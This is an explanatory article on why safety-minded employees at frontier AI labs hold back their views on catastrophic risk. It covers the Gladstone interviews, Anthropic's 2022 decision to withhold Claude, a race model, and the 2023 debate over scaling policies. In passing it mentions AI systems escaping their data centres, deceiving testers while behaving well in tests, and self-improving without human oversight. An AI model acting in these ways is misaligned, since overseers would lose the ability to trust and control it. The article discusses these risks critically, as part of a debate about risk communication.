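# Strategic reticence about AI risk among safety-minded employees of frontier labs

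## What strategic reticence is and how it can be told from other silence

Some people who build the most advanced AI systems believe that those systems could cause a catastrophe, and say so more freely to colleagues than to the public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", though he hears them express fear in private. Axios quoted his post in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

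Strategic reticence means saying less than one believes, or nothing, because one expects silence to do more good than speech. Silence that lacks the belief, the choice to withhold it, or the aim of helping others is not strategic reticence, though it may look the same from outside.

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report that the company Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department, defines AGI as a system that can outperform humans in every economically and strategically relevant domain. Superintelligence would go beyond AGI and be far more capable than people in nearly every field.

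In this debate, catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm of similar scale. Lab staff commonly worry that someone will build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could leave little time to solve alignment.

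### Forms and motives

Complete silence is the simplest form of reticence and probably not the most common among people who give talks and interviews. An employee can also:

- discuss her research at length and steer away from one topic, such as how soon she expects AGI;
- soften the wording, so that "this might kill everyone" becomes "there are serious open challenges";
- use technical jargon where plain words would alarm people, for instance "self-exfiltration" for an AI that escapes from its data centre;
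- state the risk and leave out the policy she thinks follows from it, such as a halt for every lab, her own included.

Not all jargon is strategic. Researchers trade estimates of "p(doom)", their personal probability of an AI catastrophe, because that is how they talk to each other. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but almost nobody outside would accept those odds from a plane or a drug. A researcher may therefore think she has been open when the public has no idea what she meant.

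An employee can do everything on the list above without saying anything false. She can still mislead by omission, which means saying only true things but leaving something out, so that listeners predictably form a false belief. For example, people who hear a safety researcher talk cheerfully about a promising technique may conclude that she thinks the situation is under control. Preference falsification goes further, in that a person expresses a view she doesn't hold because of what she expects others to think or do. She might praise her lab's plan, for instance, when she believes it will fail.

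Employees have given three reasons for holding back. One is to protect their inside influence, the power to make a lab safer by working there and being trusted by its decision-makers. An employee who embarrasses the company may lose that trust, and policymakers may stop listening to someone they see as a radical.

Another is the wish to avoid alarmism or hype. A warning outside the Overton window, the range of positions people can voice in public without being dismissed as extreme, may discredit both the speaker and the cause. It may also sound like an advertisement for a very powerful product. That fear has some basis. Axios reported that when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon, many people took his post for a blunder or for calculated fear marketing.

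The remaining reason is that speaking out could intensify the race, in which each lab or country moves faster and takes more risk because it fears that rivals will. Anyone who warns that powerful AI is close and dangerous also publicizes how close and powerful it is, which may attract money and competitors.

All three reasons are predictions about how other people will react, so they could be right one year and wrong another, and evidence can count against them.

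### Silence with other causes

Some employees keep quiet because they have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, declined to sign one. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI employees who raise concerns, he risked about $2 million in vested equity, 85% of his family's net worth at the time. A colleague who signed and then said nothing might have agreed with him on every point but kept quiet because of what she stood to lose. We could not infer from her silence whether she thought speaking out would do harm.

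Securities law can also keep employees quiet. US rules restrict what a company may say about itself as it prepares to sell shares to the public, and lawyers tend to advise staff to be careful too. Hubinger wrote his post weeks before an Anthropic share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion, so an employee who said less than he did that month may simply have been following legal advice.

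Companies also manage their message for commercial and political reasons. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had called some of the conversation about AI "not necessarily responsible". An NBC News poll had recently found that 26% of US voters viewed the technology positively and 46% negatively. An employee who softens her language after hearing such a remark from a senior executive may share his reasoning, or may just be deferring to the company's leadership.

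Employees may also stay silent because they fear for their jobs or reputations. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a policy paper, described AI employees as having no dedicated legal protection, which left them to rely on patchy state laws or present a safety concern as a matter for the US securities regulator. It also cited anonymous surveys in which employees said they feared retaliation. California has since passed a law, SB 53, that addresses part of the problem. But employees can be afraid even without a legal threat. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported on a study that put the share of AI workers who stay quiet on safety at 82%, and gave worry about reputational damage as the cause. Frontier-lab staff are a small part of "AI workers", and speaking in a meeting is different from speaking to the press. Still, people who will not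 raise a concern with their own team are unlikely to raise it with a journalist, even if they have no strategic reason to stay silent.

One way to separate fear from strategy is to ask whether the employee would still hold back if speaking could not harm her personally. If she would, the reticence is strategic. This test is hard to apply when she stays quiet to keep her influence inside the lab, because being sidelined or fired would end both her influence and her career there, and she may not know herself which loss she is avoiding.

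Anonymity offers a partial test of why someone stays silent. Someone who fears feeding a race has as much reason to avoid an anonymous leak as a signed article, because the news would do the same damage either way. Someone protecting her influence or salary can speak if nobody can trace the words to her. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement about pacing, which means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development and is weaker than a temporary pause. On 28 July the statement had 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, according to a copy of *Pacing the Frontier* saved by akrolsmir (2026). The anonymous signatories evidently did not think the message itself would do harm. A wish to keep their influence inside the companies, fear, and contractual caution would explain about equally well why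 they withheld their names.

Finally, a quiet employee may not be worried. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey that asked AI researchers, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. Of the 3,718 who answered, about 3% named existential risk, and the share was much the same in industry as in universities. A larger group mentioned the control or alignment of advanced AI, and a much larger one mentioned how people will use AI once it is released. Because the question asked for the greatest worry, the 3% would not include a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% but worries more about surveillance. The respondents were also not specifically frontier-lab staff. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that every researcher who talks about something else is hiding a fear of existential risk.

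### How private views become public

Reticent employees hide the belief that outsiders would need to measure, so outsiders learn of the reticence from anonymous sources, former employees, and the occasional current employee who admits to it.

The number of anonymous sources has grown. Axios said in September 2026 that its reporters had been talking for months with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who sounded "increasingly spooked". In November it cited more than two dozen sources for a stronger claim. As *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarised it, many employees at the two companies no longer believe that their most capable internal models can be safely released, and some of the debate is about whether to train new ones at all. AIWI has catalogued 16 anonymous cases of concern about safety or leadership at Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI between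 March 2025 and February 2026. These reports establish that such views exist inside the labs but not how many people hold them, since reporters hear from those who want to talk, and "many employees" could be fifty or a thousand.

People who leave a lab can speak under their own names, but they are not typical of those who stay, and their views may be changing as they go. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, quit Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about risk, according to Fortune (2026). He also said at the time that he had recently come to expect general AI sooner than the decades he had previously estimated. So he had at least two reasons to speak more bluntly, since he was free of a constraint and had changed his mind, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

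Admissions from current employees are the most direct and rarest evidence of strategic reticence. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has written that audiences should assume anyone publicly representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced AI at Anthropic, wrote after Coxon's resignation that concern generally increases with an employee's seniority.

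Even when people give numbers, they rarely give them for the same event. Hinton's 10% to 20% refers to human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes much less severe than extinction. Someone who says 20% in private and 10% in public might therefore be less candid in public, or might only be answering a different question.

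### The Gladstone interviews

The State Department report gives an early and unusually systematic look at what lab staff said in private. Over thirteen months, Harris and colleagues spoke with more than two hundred people. Most were outside the labs, including officials from the US, British and Canadian governments, people from cloud companies and safety organisations, and experts in security and computing. The rest were "formal and informal contacts" at the frontier labs. In a TIME article that March, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, Perrigo (2024) reported that the lab employees came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Harris and colleagues published excerpts of what some of these employees said, without naming them or their companies.

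One employee worried that their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow its work on more powerful systems. Another thought that their lab lacked the means to contain an AGI, although the lab believed AGI could come soon. Many technical staff privately thought that security at the labs would not stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing their models in a sustained attempt.

None of this contradicted what the companies said in general terms. The report notes that lab executives and staff had publicly acknowledged the dangers, and several chief executives had signed a 2023 statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Employees said only in private that their own lab's safeguards were not good enough, a claim that was more specific and more damaging to their employer.

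Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of those who shared concerns were struggling with the likelihood that blowing the whistle in public would probably end their ability to influence key decisions later. This is almost exactly the inside-influence motive, and it is the part of the interviews that bears most directly on strategic reticence. The account is second-hand, since Harris was paraphrasing people he could not name. He also described the project as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe, and these researchers had more reason to seek it out than their contented colleagues did. The interviews are good evidence that some employees reasoned this way in 2023 and early 2024, but they don't reliably show how many.

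Gladstone also polled a handful of researchers at frontier labs in December 2023 on the chance that an AI incident could lead to "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. Their estimates ranged from 4% to 20%, according to Egan's CNN story on the report, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. The report called these estimates informal and probably subject to significant bias.

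It is unclear what the researchers were estimating. Gladstone publicised the question as the chance of ending up on a path to catastrophe during 2024, which is different from the chance of an incident that year. If the question was about an incident, the fact that none occurred in 2024 is slight evidence against an answer of 20% and almost none against 4%. If it was about whether the world's course would be set that year, the absence of an incident doesn't test either answer.

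### How many lab employees take the risk seriously

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, discusses how a company could take a risk that virtually none of its employees would accept. In its toy example, a lab has two options. Option A has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing. Option B is certain to lose the lab 20% of its market share. A company that cared only about money would choose option A, because the end of the world would be no worse for its balance sheet than bankruptcy, and a 10% chance of losing everything is a smaller expected loss than a certain loss of 20%.

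The employees would presumably choose B, so the post considers mechanisms that could override them. Suppose people's guesses about the danger in option A are scattered around the true 10%. If the company hires only those whose guess is low enough to make A acceptable, its whole staff will sincerely believe A is fine. It could also hire people who are too shy to object. It could replace anyone who dissents, so that each employee expects the bad decision to go ahead with or without her. Or it could spread the facts that reveal the danger across teams that seldom talk. Ordinary competition between companies might produce all of this without anyone intending harm.

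The post offers these mechanisms as an existence proof and does not claim to describe real labs accurately. They are also useful for studying reticence, though the post does not pursue this, because hardly any of the quiet employees in them are being strategic. Most are quiet because they are unworried, timid, resigned or uninformed.

In a reply, an OpenAI employee who writes as leogao guesses that the "vast majority" of people at the company do not take extinction risk from AGI seriously, and that probably a majority do not really take AGI itself seriously. Leogao says selective hiring is "very real", but that much of it is self-selection. People who are convinced of the danger refuse to join, and people who care a lot often leave, in large part because of the stress. Leogao also says that separating teams to hide information plays little role so far, and that employees do not generally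 get fired for caring about the risk, with one arguable and complicated exception.

Another commenter found it insane that lab heads could warn of extinction while most of their staff were unconcerned, and asked whether a taboo kept colleagues from discussing it. The OpenAI employee replied that no taboo is needed to explain the indifference. The employee said that for most people a job is just a job, that the average Amazon employee has no strong opinions about the future of delivery drones, and that a company that roughly doubles in size every year cannot keep everyone's views aligned.

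This is one person's impression of one company, and a reader fairly asked what it was based on. But it can be reconciled with the more alarming reports. Marks said that concern rises with seniority, and Harris told Perrigo that the people who track the risks most closely are often the most concerned. Together, these remarks suggest that there is a worried minority, concentrated in senior posts and safety teams, within a much larger workforce that rarely thinks about the risks. If so, silence means much more from a senior safety researcher than from a typical engineer, whose silence means very little. The researcher's silence is also the most likely to be strategic, because she has influence to lose.

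A survey of lab staff could check this. In 2026 AIWI, working with Coventry University, opened an anonymous survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It has a five-minute core and an optional ten-minute extension, and every question is optional, including the name of the employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through verified entry points, asks trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and screens the responses for contradictions. AIWI promises to collect no metadata but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, a contradiction that nervous employees might well notice. AIWI intends to publish a report. The topics it lists are awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and the channels for disclosing them. Answers about barriers could help to distinguish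 fear from strategy, but the list does not include how likely respondents think a catastrophe is, so the survey would not measure the gap between what they believe privately and what they say publicly.

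## Silence to avoid speeding a race: Anthropic's early years

A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and for two years the company said little in public about how powerful it expected AI to become. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) later explained that the company's motto was "show, don't tell", and most of what it showed was safety research. Yet many people at the company had thought very rapid progress was likely ever since several of its founders worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves when trained with more computing power and data. When Anthropic set out its views at length in March 2023, it said AI might take over most or all knowledge work in the not-too-distant future.

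About three months after ChatGPT came out, Anthropic said it was speaking up because more people had become aware of AI progress. The timing is consistent with having kept quiet to avoid starting a race, because saying that AI will soon be powerful does less harm once many others are saying it. It is also consistent with having a product to sell, since Anthropic launched its chatbot, Claude, the same month.

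### What Anthropic held back

By its own account, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's later profile for TIME, places Dario Amodei's decision not to release it in the summer, when the start-up had roughly 50 people, who were in awe of what they had made. Nobody seems to dispute that Anthropic had a strong chatbot months before ChatGPT came out and did not release it.

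Accounts of the reason differ. In March 2023 Anthropic said that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, so it tried to be thoughtful even about demonstrating what its models could do. That summer the journalist Kevin Roose wrote in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* that employees had feared how people might misuse Claude. Perrigo wrote in more general terms that Amodei worried about the consequences. In February 2026, NDTV reported, Amodei told a podcast that "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race".

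The race motive predates the chief executive's account of it, which deserves some suspicion because he was describing his own restraint more than three years later. In *Core views*, Anthropic said it had started to release Claude once the best publicly available models had come closer to matching it, which makes most sense if it had worried about showing rivals something new. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, also co-wrote an October 2023 paper that credited Anthropic with delaying Claude to avoid feeding the hype. Fear of misuse was probably a real motive as well.

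Anthropic gave the same reason for not publishing most of its capability research, meaning work that makes AI better at tasks in general, such as more efficient training methods. This is much weaker evidence of a safety motive than holding back a finished product, which costs money. A company that cared only about profit would also keep its best training methods from competitors. Amodei called the decision to hold back Claude "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). That seems right, given that OpenAI's chatbot then became the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

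The company's leaders made these decisions. Claude was confidential in 2022, so an ordinary researcher at Anthropic could hardly have described it to a journalist, whatever she thought about AI races. If she chose to stay quiet about anything, it was something she was free to discuss, such as how soon she expected AGI.

### The argument for keeping quiet

The case for silence about how close AGI is goes roughly like this:

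1. Somebody with inside knowledge says, or shows with a product, that very powerful AI is close.
2. Investors, rival labs and governments decide that being first is worth more than they had thought. They put in more money and people, and some who had stayed out join in.
3. Each developer expects a rival to overtake it if it stops to test, so it tests less.
4. Powerful AI arrives sooner, with less alignment research done.

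Insiders who say that AGI is close usually add that it is dangerous, but the warning may not cancel out the excitement. Holden Karnofsky gave a reason for this in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. At the time, he helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky imagined trying to get a friend to care about AI risk. The friend won't care about the danger until he believes that AI could be enormously powerful within his lifetime, so the conversation has to start there. But that part is also easier to understand than the danger, so the friend leaves convinced that AI is a very big deal and tries to make sure that the right people build it first.

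Karnofsky called this way of thinking the competition frame, as opposed to the caution frame, in which everyone may lose if anyone builds powerful AI carelessly. In one well-known example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing, but his claim is not absurd.

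Karnofsky's essay supports reticence about AI's power and timing, but much more talk about what could go wrong. He wanted worried people to stop announcing that AI is the biggest deal ever and instead explain harder points, such as why an AI that behaves well in tests might be deceiving its testers. He thought this took back-and-forth conversation, since a listener who agrees that "AI safety is important" may have understood very little.

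The argument's strength depends heavily on step 2, and so on what the listeners already know. A confident statement from Anthropic that AI might soon do most knowledge work would have surprised many investors in 2021 but hardly any by late 2023.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of part of this reasoning. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

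A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, they find a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The model assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its choice while the others keep theirs.

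If two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2 turn out to have capabilities of 1.3 and 1.0, the outcome depends on what they know.

- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose complete safety and there is no risk of disaster.
- If each team knows only its own capability, each sets its safety at half that number. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.65, so the chance of disaster is 35%.
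- If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker one sees that it will lose unless it takes more risk. At this level of enmity it has nothing to lose, so it would abandon all precautions and score 1.0. To stay ahead, the stronger team has to cut its own safety to 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

Knowledge can also reassure. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.6, a leader that could see its lead would choose complete safety, while one that knew only its own strength would accept a 10% risk. But close races are common enough that openness does worse on average in this case. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these average chances of disaster for two teams:

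| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Once Anthropic had trained Claude, it knew what it had, so its choice in 2022 was roughly between the last two columns. The first two rows favour secrecy and the third, where enmity is moderate and a lab gains a lot by cutting corners, favours openness, but nobody knows which row the real world resembles.

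Secrecy may also change how hostile the teams are, which the model treats as fixed. Armstrong and colleagues note in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. The formulas suggest that this effect matters a lot. With μ at 2, secrecy between bitter rivals (enmity of 1) carries a 33% risk. Openness would carry the same risk if it lowered enmity to about 0.76, and less if it lowered enmity further.

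The model also leaves out most of the reasons for a public warning. Every team already knows exactly how dangerous its shortcuts are, so it would learn nothing from a warning. For the same reason, the model can't capture Karnofsky's worry that people will hear about the power and miss the danger. The number of teams is fixed within a race, whereas in reality news of progress may bring in more. The model also has no government or public watching the race.

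A regulator would greatly reduce the risk. If a government forbids any safety level below 0.5 in the example with capabilities of 1.3 and 1.0, where both teams know everything, the weaker team can score no more than 0.5. The stronger team can then win with a safety level of 0.8, which cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 20%. To set such a floor, the government has to know that the race is happening and how risky it is, so somebody has to tell it. But a government that learns how close powerful AI is might enter the race instead.

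### The physicists who tried to keep fission quiet

Physicists faced much the same choice in 1939. Katja Grace examined it in a 2015 study of Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and feared that Germany would build a bomb. Early in 1939 Szilard asked colleagues to withhold results on whether splitting a uranium atom releases enough neutrons to split more atoms. Enrico Fermi thought a bomb was a remote possibility but agreed to a delay. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris, refused, and his team published its measurements that spring. Fermi and Szilard then published theirs, because little was left to protect. Within days of the second French paper, two German chemists told their country's War Office that a nuclear explosive might be possible.

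The next attempt at secrecy, in 1940, went better. Fermi and Szilard withheld their finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and so could be used to build a reactor, and American journals began to hold back other sensitive papers. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was less pure than he realised and judged it unsuitable, and the German project continued to depend on scarce heavy water. The American figures might have exposed his mistake, although historians disagree about how much it mattered to a project that was short of much else. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

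A single refusal defeated the first attempt, and Anthropic had no agreement with anyone in 2022. The later attempt protected a specific measurement, which is easier to hide than the general idea that something is possible. Szilard was also willing to speak to governments. In 1939 he helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about a German bomb. The warning eventually led the United States to take the danger seriously, and it responded by building the bomb first.

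### What holding Claude back achieved

Anthropic's silence does not seem to have stopped rumours of its work from reaching OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, some OpenAI staff were working on an assistant in 2022, and officials considered launching a chat-based version in March 2023, alongside their next big model, GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours about Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One person recalled suddenly having to ship in two weeks. ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

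The story relies on anonymous sources, but it fits Roose's February 2023 report in The New York Times that OpenAI executives had rushed ChatGPT out partly because they feared a rival would release a chatbot first. If the story is right, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public to avoid starting a race helped to start one anyway. A rumour may even speed a race more than a release would. OpenAI could have tested a released Claude to see how far ahead it was, but with only a rumour to go on, Altman had to guess and had good reason to assume the worst.

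Holding Claude back may still have delayed the race by about four or five months, because releasing it in the summer of 2022 would probably have started the rush then. During that time Anthropic had a strong model to use for safety research, and few people outside the field were in a hurry. This was a small but real gain, and Anthropic could make it only once.

After ChatGPT's release, Anthropic had little to gain by continuing to hold Claude back. Google and others were already hurrying to release their own chatbots, and a longer delay would have hidden nothing they needed. Anthropic released Claude and went on to compete at the front of the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argued that a leading lab can also pull the others towards safer practices.

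### Why labs began to disclose

By autumn 2026, the labs were saying openly that AI might soon do much of the work of building better AI, which the race argument would have had them keep quiet. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents that work on its systems, and how it divides its computing power. The company explained that the world was considering whether to slow AI down and that the public needed more information to do so. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027.

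The labs have commercial reasons to say that progress is speeding up, since investors like to hear it. But the argument that silence avoids speeding a race has also weakened. Rival labs can see similar progress in their own models, so they learn less from an announcement than they would have in 2022. Outsiders learn a lot from one, because the acceleration shows up only when one counts models the companies have not released, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford pointed out (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better successors.) Silence would now mostly prevent voters and governments from learning how fast AI is progressing.

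Labs that want to slow down together need to see each other's progress too. On 22 November Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training, and a lower loss generally means a more capable model. He proposed a series of common limits, set partly by loss, and wanted each lab to promise to stop at each limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough to continue.

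Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, noted that labs rarely share such data, and said he was "responding in kind" with Anthropic's own curve. He wanted shared measures for pacing because he thought the labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Each lab was disclosing its capability in the hope of an agreement that would let both take more precautions, although in the 2013 model, the same exchange between hostile teams usually leads them to take fewer.

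Kaplan also explained that loss alone would make a poor limit because it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Lorica cites published data in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. An agreement to limit only pretraining would give labs a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

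Some readers took a different message from the charts. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, has a headline about Anthropic exposing three generations of "super-strong" internal models. It reported the proposal for common limits but dwelt on the unreleased models from August, September and November, and on how far the newest had moved beyond anything on sale. One headline isn't much evidence, but it is the reaction Karnofsky predicted.

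Anthropic also revealed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less computing power than outsiders had assumed. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) worried that this was very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because clusters small enough to escape notice might soon be able to train dangerous models. Another user replied that the statement covered most of the year's models and that the largest may well have used more. The figure could encourage a smaller developer who had thought the frontier out of reach. But lawmakers need it too, because California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations. A legislator who didn't know how little computing power some leading models need might leave that threshold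 too high.

Anthropic still withholds some information to avoid speeding a race. In the autumn of 2026 it gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, unusually deep access to its internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sharing its rough pace of progress while withholding details that might help competitors keep up looks more sensible than Anthropic's approach in 2022, though it also suits the company's commercial interests.

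Even so, outsiders can't check a conclusion when they can't see the evidence, and the public version may be tidier than the private one. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning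 threshold.

It is hard to see how the words "roughly two" could have helped a rival lab. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. He suggested that Congress subpoena the redacted material.

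## Asking for what seems feasible: the 2023 dispute over honesty and scaling policies

By the autumn of 2023, nobody could hide that AI was advancing quickly, and safety-minded people began to argue about a different kind of reticence. Some of them privately wanted all work towards AGI to stop but lobbied for milder measures without saying so, because they expected to be more persuasive that way, and their critics called this lying.

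Britain was to host the first international summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November 2023, and its government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies beforehand. Labs and their allies were promoting responsible scaling policies (RSPs). In an RSP, a lab states in advance which AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current safeguards, and promises stronger safeguards or a halt once its models exceed those capabilities. ARC Evals, later renamed METR, had developed the idea, and Anthropic had published the first RSP in September.

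### The accusation

In late October, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the AI company Conjecture, published an essay called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had discussed halting AGI progress with safety researchers, investors, business people and politicians, and had heard the same reasoning too often. People told them that a halt would be great but was infeasible, so one should argue for something feasible. By this reasoning, admitting to an extreme belief loses the audience for the feasible proposal, so one should be tactical in what one says but never lie outright.

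Leahy and Gabe argued that she is still lying, because a person lies whenever she hides her beliefs in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever her intentions. They added that she does it for personal gain, because she gets influence in return. Their main example was the scaling policies, which supporters praised loudly while keeping quiet about their belief that a saner world would already have stopped. As a result, Leahy and Gabe kept hearing that they were a small minority and that the safety community had found an acceptable way to carry on. They could name very few people who had clearly called for a stop. One was Nate Soares, who later objected to lab researchers' silence.

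They also thought the tactic defeats itself. A tactical speaker treats the Overton window as fixed, when her own silence and her colleagues' silence help to keep it where it is. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a mechanism of this kind in 1978. Suppose 100 experts all want a stop. The first will say so whatever the others do, the second will once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all 100 end up speaking. If the second expert instead waits for two others, only the first speaks. The public then takes the first for an eccentric and the other 99 for moderates, although all 100 still want a stop.

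If the safety community is like this, its public moderation is poor evidence of what its members think. But the model also explains why a lone employee may keep quiet, since she could be right that she would lose influence by speaking and persuade nobody. Leahy and Gabe accepted that candour would hurt at first, and they proposed that people speak together. ARC and the funder Open Philanthropy would announce that AGI progress should stop and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying. Safety staff at the labs would then echo them, followed by any lab leaders who agreed.

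One commenter, who had talked to policy staff while evaluating grants, described pressure in the other direction. Established advocates in Washington feared that an amateur would pitch a proposal clumsily, and that congressional staff would then laugh at the same idea when a professional brought it six months later. The commenter thought this fear was reasonable but guessed that it pushed everyone towards the same cautious message, and that the Overton window would shift faster if people felt freer to disagree in public.

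### The replies

Several readers agreed with much of the essay but disputed the word "lying". On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Leahy and Gabe also posted it, one reader argued that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, and is dishonest only if she misrepresents her preference for $20 elsewhere. On LessWrong, a commenter made the same point about people who argue for partial cuts in nuclear weapons without adding that world peace would be better.

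These comparisons work because the audience can fill in what the speaker leaves out. Everyone assumes that an arms-control campaigner would like world peace, but the commenter conceded that there was probably less such common knowledge about AI. A politician who heard a lab researcher praise scaling policies in 2023 would hardly have guessed that the researcher wanted every lab to close its AGI programme.

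Other critics denied that the people under attack wanted an immediate stop at all. One commenter gave rough estimates of the chance of doom under different policies:

| Policy | Chance of doom |
|---|---|
| No particular policy assumed | 35% |
| A pause on scaling by executive order in 2024 | 25% |
| A good regulator enforcing something like scaling policies | 5% |
| A worldwide halt to all AI progress, hardware included, for ten years or more | 3% |

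Somebody with these estimates would sincerely prefer the regulator to the American pause. She would also have to agree that a worldwide halt was best, but only by two percentage points. Leaving out the 35% risk would therefore be a much more serious omission than leaving out her ideal policy. The figures are off the cuff and assume that each policy actually happens, so they aren't enough to decide which one to campaign for.

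Another commenter doubted the 5%, reasoning that without objective tests that every lab had agreed to, a lab that saw danger could always argue that pausing alone would do no good.

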